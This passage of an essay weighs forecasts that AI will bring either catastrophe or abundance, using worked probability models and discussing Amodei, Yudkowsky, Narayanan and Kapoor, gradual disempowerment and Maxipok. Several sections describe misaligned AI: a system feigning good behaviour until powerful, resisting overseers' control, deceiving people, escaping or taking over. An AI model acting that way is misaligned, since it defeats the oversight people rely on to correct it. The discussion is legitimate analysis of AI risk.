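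Taken strictly, the forecasts "success brings abundance" and "failure brings catastrophe" together rule out any middling future, but few people mean them that strictly. Suppose that success brings abundance 90% of the time, failure brings catastrophe 70% of the time, and the remaining cases are middling. The probability of a middling future is then between 10% and 30%, whatever the probability of success, while the probability of catastrophe can be anything from 0 to 70%. Readers therefore can't tell which extreme to expect unless the speaker also gives a probability of success.

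A condition can also make a forecast true by definition, as in "catastrophe if we don't solve safety" if "solving safety" only means "avoiding catastrophe". "If everything goes right" has the same weakness, since one could explain away any disappointment by saying that something went wrong. A useful condition is one that people can check before they know the outcome, for example that developers can reliably detect when a system is pursuing a goal they didn't give it.

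Amodei makes his conditional forecast easier to test by giving particulars. He doesn't think powerful AI would transform the world within days, because experiments on cells and animals take time and clinical trials take longer, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He thinks the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more, and he imagines the defeat of most diseases within five to ten years. If an aligned "country of geniuses in a datacenter" arrived and most diseases were still around ten years later, his forecast for medicine would be wrong, regardless of how likely that arrival had been.

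But listeners can infer little about a speaker's overall forecast from even a precise conditional. Consider someone who gives superintelligence only a 5% chance this century but shares the earlier example's probabilities if it arrives, which were 25% for catastrophe, 10% for a middle outcome and 65% for abundance. Overall, this person gives catastrophe a probability of about 1%, abundance about 3% and a middle outcome more than 95%. They could still sincerely warn of extinction in one talk and promise the end of disease in another, provided they began both with "if". Reading a speaker's two statements as conditionals can therefore make them consistent even when the forecast has a single peak, so that consistency is no evidence of a forecast with two.

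### When the condition is the speaker's own choice

Suppose a man at a party says he will probably crash if he drives home. A good friend will ask for his keys rather than ask how likely he is to drive. If he said there was a 40% chance he would drive, he would be talking about his own decision as if it were somebody else's.

The heads of AI companies are partly in this man's position. When one of them warns of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence carelessly, his own company is one of those that might do so. But he doesn't decide for his rivals or for governments, so he can reasonably treat part of the condition as something to predict. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it, but that "our actions can greatly change" how likely the risks are. Quartz summarizes one thesis of his January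 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as the claim that the prize is too tempting for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down.

On this view, people can choose how to build powerful AI, but they can only forecast whether someone will build it. The view would also suit an executive who didn't want to defend a decision to build. Calling the technology inevitable treats that decision as outside anyone's control, although the market forces include the speaker's own plans. The claim that nobody can stop building is weakest for the speaker's own company, which could stop even if that made no difference to the others.

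To choose between options, people need to know how likely an outcome is under each one. Suppose an adviser thinks that catastrophe has a 10% chance if governments agree a strict treaty on AI and a 60% chance if they don't, and gives the treaty even odds. Her overall figure is 35%, which averages the two cases, but a legislator deciding whether to support the treaty needs the separate figures. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly because "you want action-conditional doom". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction.

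Some commenters on the post found his question no easier. One asked whose policy he meant, since a United Nations treaty is very different from a set of American regulations. Another objected that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, rather than simply preventing it or failing to. A commenter who thinks "constantly" about AI takeover preferred to estimate the chance of a bad outcome given a level of difficulty and a strategy for reducing the risk. This approach still gives a probability, and it also shows what people could change.

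A warning may also change the odds that its condition is met. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If they succeed, superintelligence will kill no one, but their claim that building it would kill everyone may still have been true. If either of them estimated the overall probability of extinction, he would have to guess how effective their book will be.

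Promises can work in the same way, which is the best reply to the complaint that conditional promises forecast too little. Perhaps Amodei was setting a goal. He writes that there has to be "something we're fighting for", and that fear can motivate people but they also need hope. He calls 20% annual growth in the developing world "a dream scenario, not what happens by default", and says that everyone must work together to make it more likely. A climber can sincerely promise herself that she will reach the summit while thinking she has a one-in-five chance. She would be insincere if she didn't want to get there or knew that no route existed.

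The reply works well for the parts of the essay about growth and democracy, but less well for the medical parts. Amodei introduces the essay's contents as "predictions" that he means "earnestly and sincerely". He also hopes that his guesses "capture the flavor of what will happen", with no condition attached. He seems to be predicting in some places and urging action in others.

When a promise of abundance is meant as a goal, the speaker is stating what they want, not what they expect. The promise is therefore consistent with a warning of catastrophe and with almost any other forecast, including one that gives abundance a 5% chance and a muddle 80%. An investor or a voter who took it as a prediction would be more hopeful than the speaker had given them reason to be.

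### Given what, by when, and how likely is the condition?

A listener can turn a statement about AI's extreme outcomes into a forecast by asking what the speaker assumes, by when they expect the outcome, and how likely they think it is. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that someone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding much like today's. The thesis includes no date or probability, so readers can't tell from it how likely Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is.

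In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a conversation from early 2025, Amodei predicted AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two, three or maybe four years. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He said progress could also stop within months, and people might then "spend the next ten years laughing at me", but he wouldn't bet on it.

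If his later 25% and 75% were conditional on AI of that kind, they can be multiplied by the probability that it arrives. With a 75% chance of arrival, the probability of a very bad result is about 19% and that of a very good one about 56%. The remaining 25% covers futures in which such AI hasn't arrived by about 2029. It arrives later in some of those futures, so the two extremes would together be more likely over a longer period. He also gave the two sets of odds on different occasions and may not have had the same technology in mind. And if his 25% and 75% already allowed for the chance that progress stops, multiplying them by 75% counts that chance twice. His interviewer at the Axios summit could have settled that last point by asking what the odds were conditional on.

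## Why AI might leave little between catastrophe and abundance

Even if Amodei had replied that his odds assumed very powerful AI, a listener could still wonder why such a technology would so rarely lead to anything between catastrophe and abundance. Steam engines, electricity and the internet each brought a mixture of good and bad, so a forecast of only ruin or only paradise would have been wrong for any of them.

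People who expect AI to be different tend to rely on one of three arguments. The first is based on the power of the technology, the second on the goals of a superintelligence, and the third on the instability of any outcome between catastrophe and abundance. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and the three don't all lead to the same shape of forecast.

### More power and a wider range

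The argument from power has two premises:

1. Advanced AI will change the world far more than any earlier technology could, whether people direct it or it acts for itself.
2. More power makes the best reachable outcome better and the worst one worse.

Therefore AI's possible outcomes are more spread out than those of earlier technologies.

A more powerful technology can do both more good and more harm. A person can use a hammer to build a shed or break a window, while a country can use nuclear physics to power its own cities or destroy another country's. This widens the range of possible outcomes, but it doesn't explain why a forecast would have two peaks, because a distribution with one peak still has only one when stretched.

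Widening the range of outcomes far enough can still leave little in the middle. Suppose outcomes follow a normal curve, with catastrophe more than two units below the centre and abundance more than two units above it. With a standard deviation of 1, the middle holds about 95% of the probability. With a standard deviation of 4 it holds 38%, and with 10 it holds 16%, leaving 42% at each end. So a forecaster could predict a nearly empty middle from AI's power alone, but only by assuming that its effects vary enormously more than anything people are used to. Having the power to reach an extreme also doesn't mean reaching it. Several governments have had large nuclear arsenals for decades, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

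The range of outcomes also depends on how many actors hold power. If a hundred equally strong actors push the world in independent directions, the standard deviation of their average effect is a tenth of what it would be for one actor alone. AI would therefore widen the range most if it also concentrated power.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of sudden great power. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed a great deal. They emphasise that an AI method affects the world only after companies turn it into products, people take up the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first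 central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line.

AI takes longer to adopt where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing depended partly on conclusions doctors had already reached. Even when people adopt AI easily, they may use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

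Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power has to rise with it, because people choose what to connect a system to and can monitor, restrict or switch it off. An impressive new model is therefore not evidence against their view. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends the point to AI that improves its own design. Many of the limits on such a system lie outside it, in laboratories, regulators and customers' habits, so a better design doesn't remove them.

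*AI as Normal Technology* predicts harms that include job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. It calls these extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, which places them between catastrophe and abundance. In slides with the same title, Narayanan summarises the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

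People who expect superintelligence disagree, partly because they doubt that those outside limits would hold. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will make irrelevant any calculations about what AI can't do. A 2026 critique on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The critique seems right on this point, since farming took thousands of years to spread and still changed almost everything about human life.

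Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities, so a reader could agree with them about the median and still give catastrophe a 20% chance. They leave out military AI and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. These limits make their essay a much better objection to a two-peaked forecast for 2040 than to one for 2140.

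Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept either alone. Someone who accepted only the economic argument would expect cures and wealth to arrive slowly, but might expect the dangers much sooner, because an AI that escaped its overseers could do harm before hospitals had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. A reader who couldn't decide between them and the AI Futures Project would end up with a forecast with three peaks, one of them between catastrophe and abundance.

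### One superintelligence and its goals

Power alone gives no reason for a valley between the extremes. The second argument does, because it makes the future hinge on a single fact:

1. At some point a superintelligence, or a group of them with much the same goals, will be able to decide the future whether or not people agree.
2. Its goals will either match human aims or not, and a near miss will be almost as bad as a wide one.
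3. If the goals match, the result will be abundance. If they don't, it will be catastrophe.

Therefore nearly all the probability lies at the two extremes, and the chance of a match decides how much lies at each.

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the second premise in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that human values have many parts, and that a future that kept all but one of them might be worth almost nothing. In one of his examples, beings who never got bored but had every other human value might repeat a single excellent experience forever.

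How bad a near miss would be depends on whether the AI gives something people value the wrong weight or leaves it out entirely. Suppose a superintelligence divides the world's resources between two things people need, safety and freedom, and that people's lives go as well as the square root of the two shares multiplied together. An even split is best. If the AI gives 60% to one and 40% to the other, people still get 98% of the best possible result, and at 90% and 10% they get 60%. If the AI has never learned that freedom matters and spends nothing on it, they get nothing. But if extra safety could fully make up for lost freedom, leaving freedom out would do no harm. The second premise therefore assumes both that people value some things that nothing else can replace and that developers will probably leave one out.

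*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would ignore people, though this is possible in principle. Computing uses physical resources that people also want. People will also try to keep control of any AI they build, which gives the AI a reason to resist even if it has no interest in them. The paper also cites Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro for the idea of *instrumental convergence*, that certain means, above all power, are useful for almost any end. For example, a system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them if it controlled the Earth.

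Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would be caught long before it ran anything. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, so no organisation would give it more important work. A system might get past this filter by behaving well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem that better AI also helps people to detect. Much of the disagreement about alignment is about detection, because the filter works only if the overseers' tools improve as fast as the systems they inspect.

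Survival may also take much less than a full match. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people would survive if powerful AI systems had no wish to destroy them. The systems might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. They might also take over the Earth and keep humanity in something like a wildlife refuge, or run the world's government and otherwise leave people alone. Some people might come to worship them, which needn't be a horrible life. Some of these futures would count as catastrophe if humanity's loss of control were permanent and severe enough, but a life of ease under a distant AI government is hard to put in the same category as everyone's death.

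They don't think indifference would last. If a company's AI flew off into space without harming anyone, the company would try to build one that stayed and made money.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive because it would depend on them for power stations, chips and cables. The essay also denies that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many animals more intelligent than any plant. This weakens the idea that intelligence decides who survives, but it is not very reassuring, since the plants had no goals. The essay accepts that AI's dependence on people would end if machines ran the whole chain of production, from mines to chip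 factories. Its argument is therefore a reason to expect the danger to come later, leaving people time to intervene, but it gives less reason to expect safety once that dependence ends.

The argument so far has assumed a single set of goals. Suppose that ten superintelligences share power equally, and that each has an independent 70% chance of having the right goals. There is about a 3% chance that all ten have the right goals, a negligible chance that none do, and about a 92% chance that between five and nine do. If the future reflects the balance among them, it will most likely be mixed.

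However, companies use similar training methods, so all ten systems might share the same fault and behave like a single system. Ten systems are also more dangerous than one if any of them could kill everyone, because the chance that at least one has the wrong goals is 97%. Cappelen and colleagues count a stalemate among misaligned AIs as a possible way for humanity to survive, but they expect the balance to shift as new abilities appear. Over thousands of years, a single bad period would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

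*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, which predicts a compromise among many parties, also questions how likely the best outcomes are. It says alignment may well be relatively easy, but doubts that humanity would use it for anything as ambitious as *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. People who could have something close to the best possible future might settle for a compromise among the wishes they already have.

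The essay calls its reasons a "quick and dirty list" and doesn't defend them at length. But Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point to the essay's about trading with AI. They suggest that AI systems may be more likely to settle into peace if people treat them as partners with rights of their own than if people try to dominate them.

Christiano has argued that an AI's goals don't have to be right at the start. A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and helps them see what needs correcting. He thinks a roughly corrigible system would help its overseers repair its remaining faults. If each round of repair halves the error, a system that begins 20% off is only 1.25% off after four rounds. A deceptive system could pretend to cooperate. But even if Christiano is right, middling outcomes remain unlikely, because systems that start close enough to the target get closer, while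 those that start too far away resist repair and stay wrong. Repair turns near misses into successes, which shifts probability from catastrophe to the good outcome.

### Losing control without a decisive failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI betraying them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without them. Around 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even autocrats need most of their subjects to go along with them.

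AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and households would stop earning wages. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss would make the next harder to resist, because companies could spend their new wealth on lobbying and persuasion, and politicians and voters who might have protected human jobs would come under pressure not to.

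If this is right, people in general could end up unable to influence anything important even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The future would then not depend on whether a superintelligence has the right goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

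They describe a milder and a harsher version. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth and may grow richer through shares or government payments, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and wider audiences for their art but are marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently thriving economy.

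For a few decades, relative disempowerment could look much like the abundance that AI companies promise, with disease falling and incomes rising. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's life got worse than it is now. People who disagree about the value of self-government would place it at opposite ends of the range from catastrophe to abundance.

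Their account therefore has no single turning point, but the future it describes is not much milder, since they expect the drift to end in a permanent loss of control, and possibly in extinction, if nothing stops it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. In both accounts, the middle ground between catastrophe and abundance is a temporary stage.

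### Middle worlds that do not last

An *absorbing state* is a condition that, once entered, is never left. Extinction is the clearest case. The argument that the middle is temporary goes like this:

1. Catastrophe is an absorbing state, and so is abundance once people have made it secure.
2. In every period, a middle world has some chance of moving into each of these states, and the chance doesn't dwindle away.
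3. No other state is absorbing.

Therefore, given enough time, nearly all the probability ends up at catastrophe or abundance.

A small model shows how this works. Suppose that in each decade a middle world has a 10% chance of permanent catastrophe, a 30% chance of reaching secure plenty, and a 60% chance of staying as it is. The probability that it is still in the middle after n decades is 0.6 multiplied by itself n times. The probability of catastrophe by then is

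0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.25 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ),

and the probability of plenty is three times as large.

| Time from now | Catastrophe | Still in the middle | Secure plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decade | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Two decades | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| Five decades | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| Ten decades | 25% | under 1% | 75% |

Over time, the probabilities approach 25% for catastrophe and 75% for plenty, which happen to be the odds Amodei gave. A person could arrive at those odds without believing that any one machine or year will decide everything. The shape of this forecast also depends on the deadline. After ten years most of the probability is still in the middle, and after fifty almost all of it is split between catastrophe and plenty.

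The final split depends only on the ratio between the chances of the two ways out of the middle, while the time it takes depends on their sum. If the chances were 1% and 3% per decade, the limit would still be 25 to 75, but after a century about two-thirds of the probability would remain in the middle. It would take more than 560 years for that share to fall below a tenth. So even a sound argument about the very long run can be a poor guide to what anyone alive today will see.

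Cappelen and colleagues give some support to the claim that outcomes between catastrophe and abundance are unstable, although they are writing about whether people could keep watch over dangerous AI for thousands of years. They argue that safety measures can fail at weak points, such as a tired operator or a faulty off switch, and that small independent risks add up. They also doubt that developers would stop at a safe system. They expect researchers to build a stronger one, sometimes accepting a little less control in exchange for a lot more power.

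These routes all lead to catastrophe. A model that included only them would eventually have one peak instead of two, so the argument also needs a separate case for abundance. That abundance must also be secure. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing into catastrophe each decade, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The chance of leaving the middle may also fall as people learn. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaves out the people who would fight back. People respond to what they think a technology will do to them, sometimes before it happens, just as depositors who believe a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. A widespread belief that AI was about to make people powerless could start strikes, bans or political movements.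 Jedlička expects such reactions to make paths branch or reverse, which would widen the range of plausible futures.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think competition would push aside those who resisted. Neither side can settle this from history, because past strikes and mutinies depended on employers and rulers needing their workers and soldiers.

Even modest learning would change the model a good deal. If the total chance of leaving the middle starts at 40% a decade and halves every decade after that, about 39% of the probability stays in the middle permanently. Some also stays there if middle worlds differ in how likely they are to leave. If half of them have an 80% chance of leaving each decade and the other half have none, the average chance in the first decade is still 40%, but half the probability stays in the middle permanently.

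A third absorbing state has a similar effect. Suppose a middle world also has a 5% chance each decade of becoming a stable autocracy, which lowers its chance of remaining a middle world to 55%. The long-run probabilities become about 22% for catastrophe, 67% for plenty and 11% for autocracy.

Past autocracies have all ended, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason why a future one might not. Its rulers would no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers who could withdraw their cooperation. If such a regime cured most diseases and allowed people fairly comfortable lives, it would be a lasting middle outcome. Calling every permanent autocracy a catastrophe would reduce the possibilities to two outcomes again, but a warning of catastrophe would then cover many futures in which billions of people are alive and well fed.

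### Surviving because powerful AI never arrives

A world between catastrophe and abundance also lasts if nobody can build the technology that would end it. *AI Survival Stories* groups the ways humanity might survive into four. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI does become extremely powerful, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries.

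Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, each of which matters only if the ones before it have failed. The probability of doom is the probability that all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

The last column of the table gives the results for several imaginary forecasters, whose estimates also show how they divide up the probability of survival.

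| Forecaster | Survival without powerful AI | Survival with powerful AI | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (each layer 90%) | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist (each layer 50%) | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| "Alignment fan" | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 34% | 19% | 48% |
| Pessimist (each layer 10%) | 19% | 15% | 66% |

The strong optimist is optimistic almost entirely because they think powerful AI will probably never arrive. They therefore have almost no fear of doom, but also almost no hope of the cures and riches that powerful AI is supposed to bring. Without it, people might still live well, benefit from weaker systems, and cure cancer by slower means. But that would not fulfill the promise of abundance, which was about what far more capable AI would do.

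The numbers are illustrative, and the "survival with powerful AI" column includes futures in which AI systems govern humanity, so abundance could be much less likely than the column's figures. Even so, none of the five forecasters gives less than 19% to survival without powerful AI. A forecaster can therefore have a low p(doom) and still put most of the probability on outcomes between catastrophe and abundance, so "we will probably survive" is a much weaker claim than "it will probably go really, really well".

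A forecast that assumes powerful AI will arrive leaves out the first column. Under that assumption, the alignment fan, who gives alignment a 50% chance and a technical plateau only 10%, puts doom at 30% and survival at 70%, close to Amodei's odds. Without it, the same person gives a higher probability to powerful AI never arriving than to doom.

The two plateaus differ in how long they are likely to last. If extremely powerful AI is scientifically impossible, the plateau is permanent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it is impossible, partly because many of the obstacles researchers now point to, such as a shortage of training data, seem likelier to matter for decades than for millennia. A ban lasts only while governments keep enforcing it against companies and rivals with a great deal to gain by breaking it. The successful reactions to past accidents that they discuss, such as the abandonment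 of airships after the Hindenburg disaster, are far too recent to show that a ban could last a thousand years. A forecaster who expected a ban to fail eventually would have to treat it as a temporary middle state that could still lead to either catastrophe or abundance.

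## Whether every future that avoids catastrophe would be very good

If all futures without a catastrophe were about equally good, anyone who cared about the long run could focus solely on avoiding catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb close to this, called *Maxipok*, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines an *existential catastrophe* as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

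Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that people might also improve the far future in smaller ways that last, much as the men who wrote the United States constitution still influence American policy. In an e-mail that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom replied that the idea of existential risk is more useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they varied continuously, people would need "a more complicated calculation". He thought extinction was "quite dichotomous", and mentioned the idea that many good enough civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", or get ever closer to the best possible course. But he conceded that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary more or less continuously and make the long-term outcome better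 or worse to match.

The reconciling claim needs a similar division, at least for AI. Someone who gives middle outcomes little probability must think that AI will nearly always bring abundance if it doesn't end in catastrophe. Even if the bad outcomes cluster tightly, the remaining futures could range from dreary to wonderful.

### Dichotomy and the world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned Bostrom's remark into a precise thesis in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought. They consider how much intelligent life of human origin will change the value of the universe, and how probability is spread over the possible answers. *Dichotomy* is the thesis that this distribution is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". In other words, substantial probability clusters at low or near-zero value and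 at some high value, with little between, and no action can move an outcome outside the two clusters.

This is a stronger thesis than the reconciling claim. It covers everything that people and their successors will ever do, including what they do with other galaxies, and it implies a limit on what anyone can change. A company leader who expects AI to bring either ruin or plenty by 2050 doesn't have to accept it.

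MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy, and they think Maxipok can lead people to make the future worse. In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. This government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

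Suppose extinction scores 0, survival without a world government scores 1, and survival with one scores 0.95. If uniting would remove a 1% risk of extinction, the expected value is 0.99 without the new government and 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the governments should unite anyway. With these scores, uniting would be better only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

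MacAskill and Assadi use a short formula to separate the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript x marks an action, and b marks a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. If catastrophe is worth zero, the action's overall impact is

PₓKₓ − P_bK_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

They call (Pₓ − P_b)K_b the action's *existential impact*, because it comes from a change in the chance of catastrophe. The action's *trajectory impact*, Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b), comes from a change in how good survival is. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so its overall impact is −0.04.

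Both kinds of survival in the example, worth 0.95 and 1, would belong to any reasonable cluster of good futures. A forecast with 1% at zero and 99% between 0.95 and 1 has two very sharp peaks, but Maxipok gives the wrong answer. Maxipok works only if the differences in value among good futures are small even compared with the changes in risk that people can bring about. MacAskill and Assadi therefore add an assumption of this kind when they derive Maxipok from Dichotomy. The reconciling claim doesn't need that assumption, since a speaker could sincerely call both futures abundance.

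The example also depends on the 5% loss being permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could make institutions last, because a system that enforced a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check itself against them. They think values, institutions or divisions of power are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that an AI's values would stay fixed while it kept learning, since new experience could change what its concepts mean.

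Another commenter there objects that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one awkward case can't refute it. People who follow it may still do better than people who follow another simple rule. For instance, a third commenter points out that rival governments might agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. The second commenter also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, that *most* permanent changes that lead away from the best futures would destroy more than 90% of the value. The world government would then be an exception.

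### Would surviving societies converge?

Bostrom's remark about the "optimal track" suggests one argument for Dichotomy. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. No rival or evolutionary pressure forces him towards the best society, so what happens depends mostly on what he wants. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would persuade him, he might even avoid hearing them to protect his existing goals.

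Wealth gives a more interesting reason to expect convergence. People tire of spending on themselves, but someone who wants to relieve suffering may value the millionth rescue as much as the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = ln(x) + y / 1,000,000,

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. An extra dollar on herself adds 1/x, which falls below one millionth once x passes a million dollars. She spends her first million on herself and every dollar after that on doing good. With a billion dollars, she gives away 99.9%, although her wish to do good was weak to begin with.

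MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same arithmetic applies to anything a person never tires of. Some people might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or to live as long as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, perhaps none of them will ever have enough. And people who do spend their fortunes on what they think is right may be mistaken about it and, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

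A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks people's moral views might still converge if they want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, because they could pool their evidence. The argument doesn't work for someone who just wants to help chickens and someone who just wants to help cows, because no fact will settle their disagreement. Even where it works, it gives us reason to expect similar futures, but not necessarily good ones. If everybody converged on a mediocre society, the futures that avoid catastrophe would still cluster tightly, but the promise of abundance would be false.

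### A ceiling on value

Another way to defend Dichotomy is to argue that value has a ceiling, so the best futures are easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a *Common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most people would find it hard to imagine anything much better. They wouldn't give it up for a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

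A curve that flattens out can represent this. Suppose a society with total wellbeing w has a value of tanh(w), which climbs steeply from zero and then levels off towards 1. A society with w = 2 has a value of 0.96, and one with ten times as much wellbeing is less than 4% better. Many quite different futures would then have almost the same value, as Dichotomy requires.

The ceiling on value must be low enough for most surviving societies to come close to it, but high enough that the universe isn't close to it already, or a long future would add little. Other civilisations make these conditions harder to meet. If there are a vast number of them, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the universe's total value, and a curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. A human society ten times as large would then add about ten times as much value, even with the ceiling.

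There also seems to be no limit to how bad a future could be. If a future full of beings in agony grew to ten times the size, it would seem roughly ten times as bad. On this view, the values of bad futures extend far below zero instead of clustering near it. MacAskill and Assadi note that with about 10²² star systems in reach, even a tiny chance of the worst future could outweigh the capped value of all the good ones. Survival would then be bad in expectation, a conclusion defenders of Maxipok would not want. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks hellish futures are very unlikely as long as beings can end their own lives, except perhaps where somebody creates suffering as a threat.

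*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers limiting only the value of the difference humanity makes, which removes the problem of other civilisations. But if goods and bads have separate limits, a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of an enormous future. Suppose a Common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit for goods, and the same amount of suffering gets halfway to an equal limit for bads. If a civilisation filled every reachable star with happy lives, apart from one star system's worth of suffering, it would score almost 1 for goods and lose 0.5 for bads, leaving it just under half of the maximum.

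Subtracting all the bads from all the goods before applying the ceiling avoids this result but produces another odd one. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally weighty suffering would cancel out, making the future no better than extinction. Adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future very good.

### When only the best use of resources counts

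Dichotomy might also be true because the best use of matter and energy is vastly better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources *valorium*. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. If so, a civilisation that fills its territory with anything else produces almost no value by comparison. More precisely, they ask whether the other likely positive uses are worth, on average, less than a thousandth of the best.

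The evidence is mixed on whether the best experiences are far better than ordinary good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In a survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, over half put the ratio at two or more. On the other hand, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may work similarly. In informal polls, people generally refused a 50% risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but they may just be afraid of dying or unable to imagine such experiences.

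MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they reject the shortcut of arguing from the claim that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

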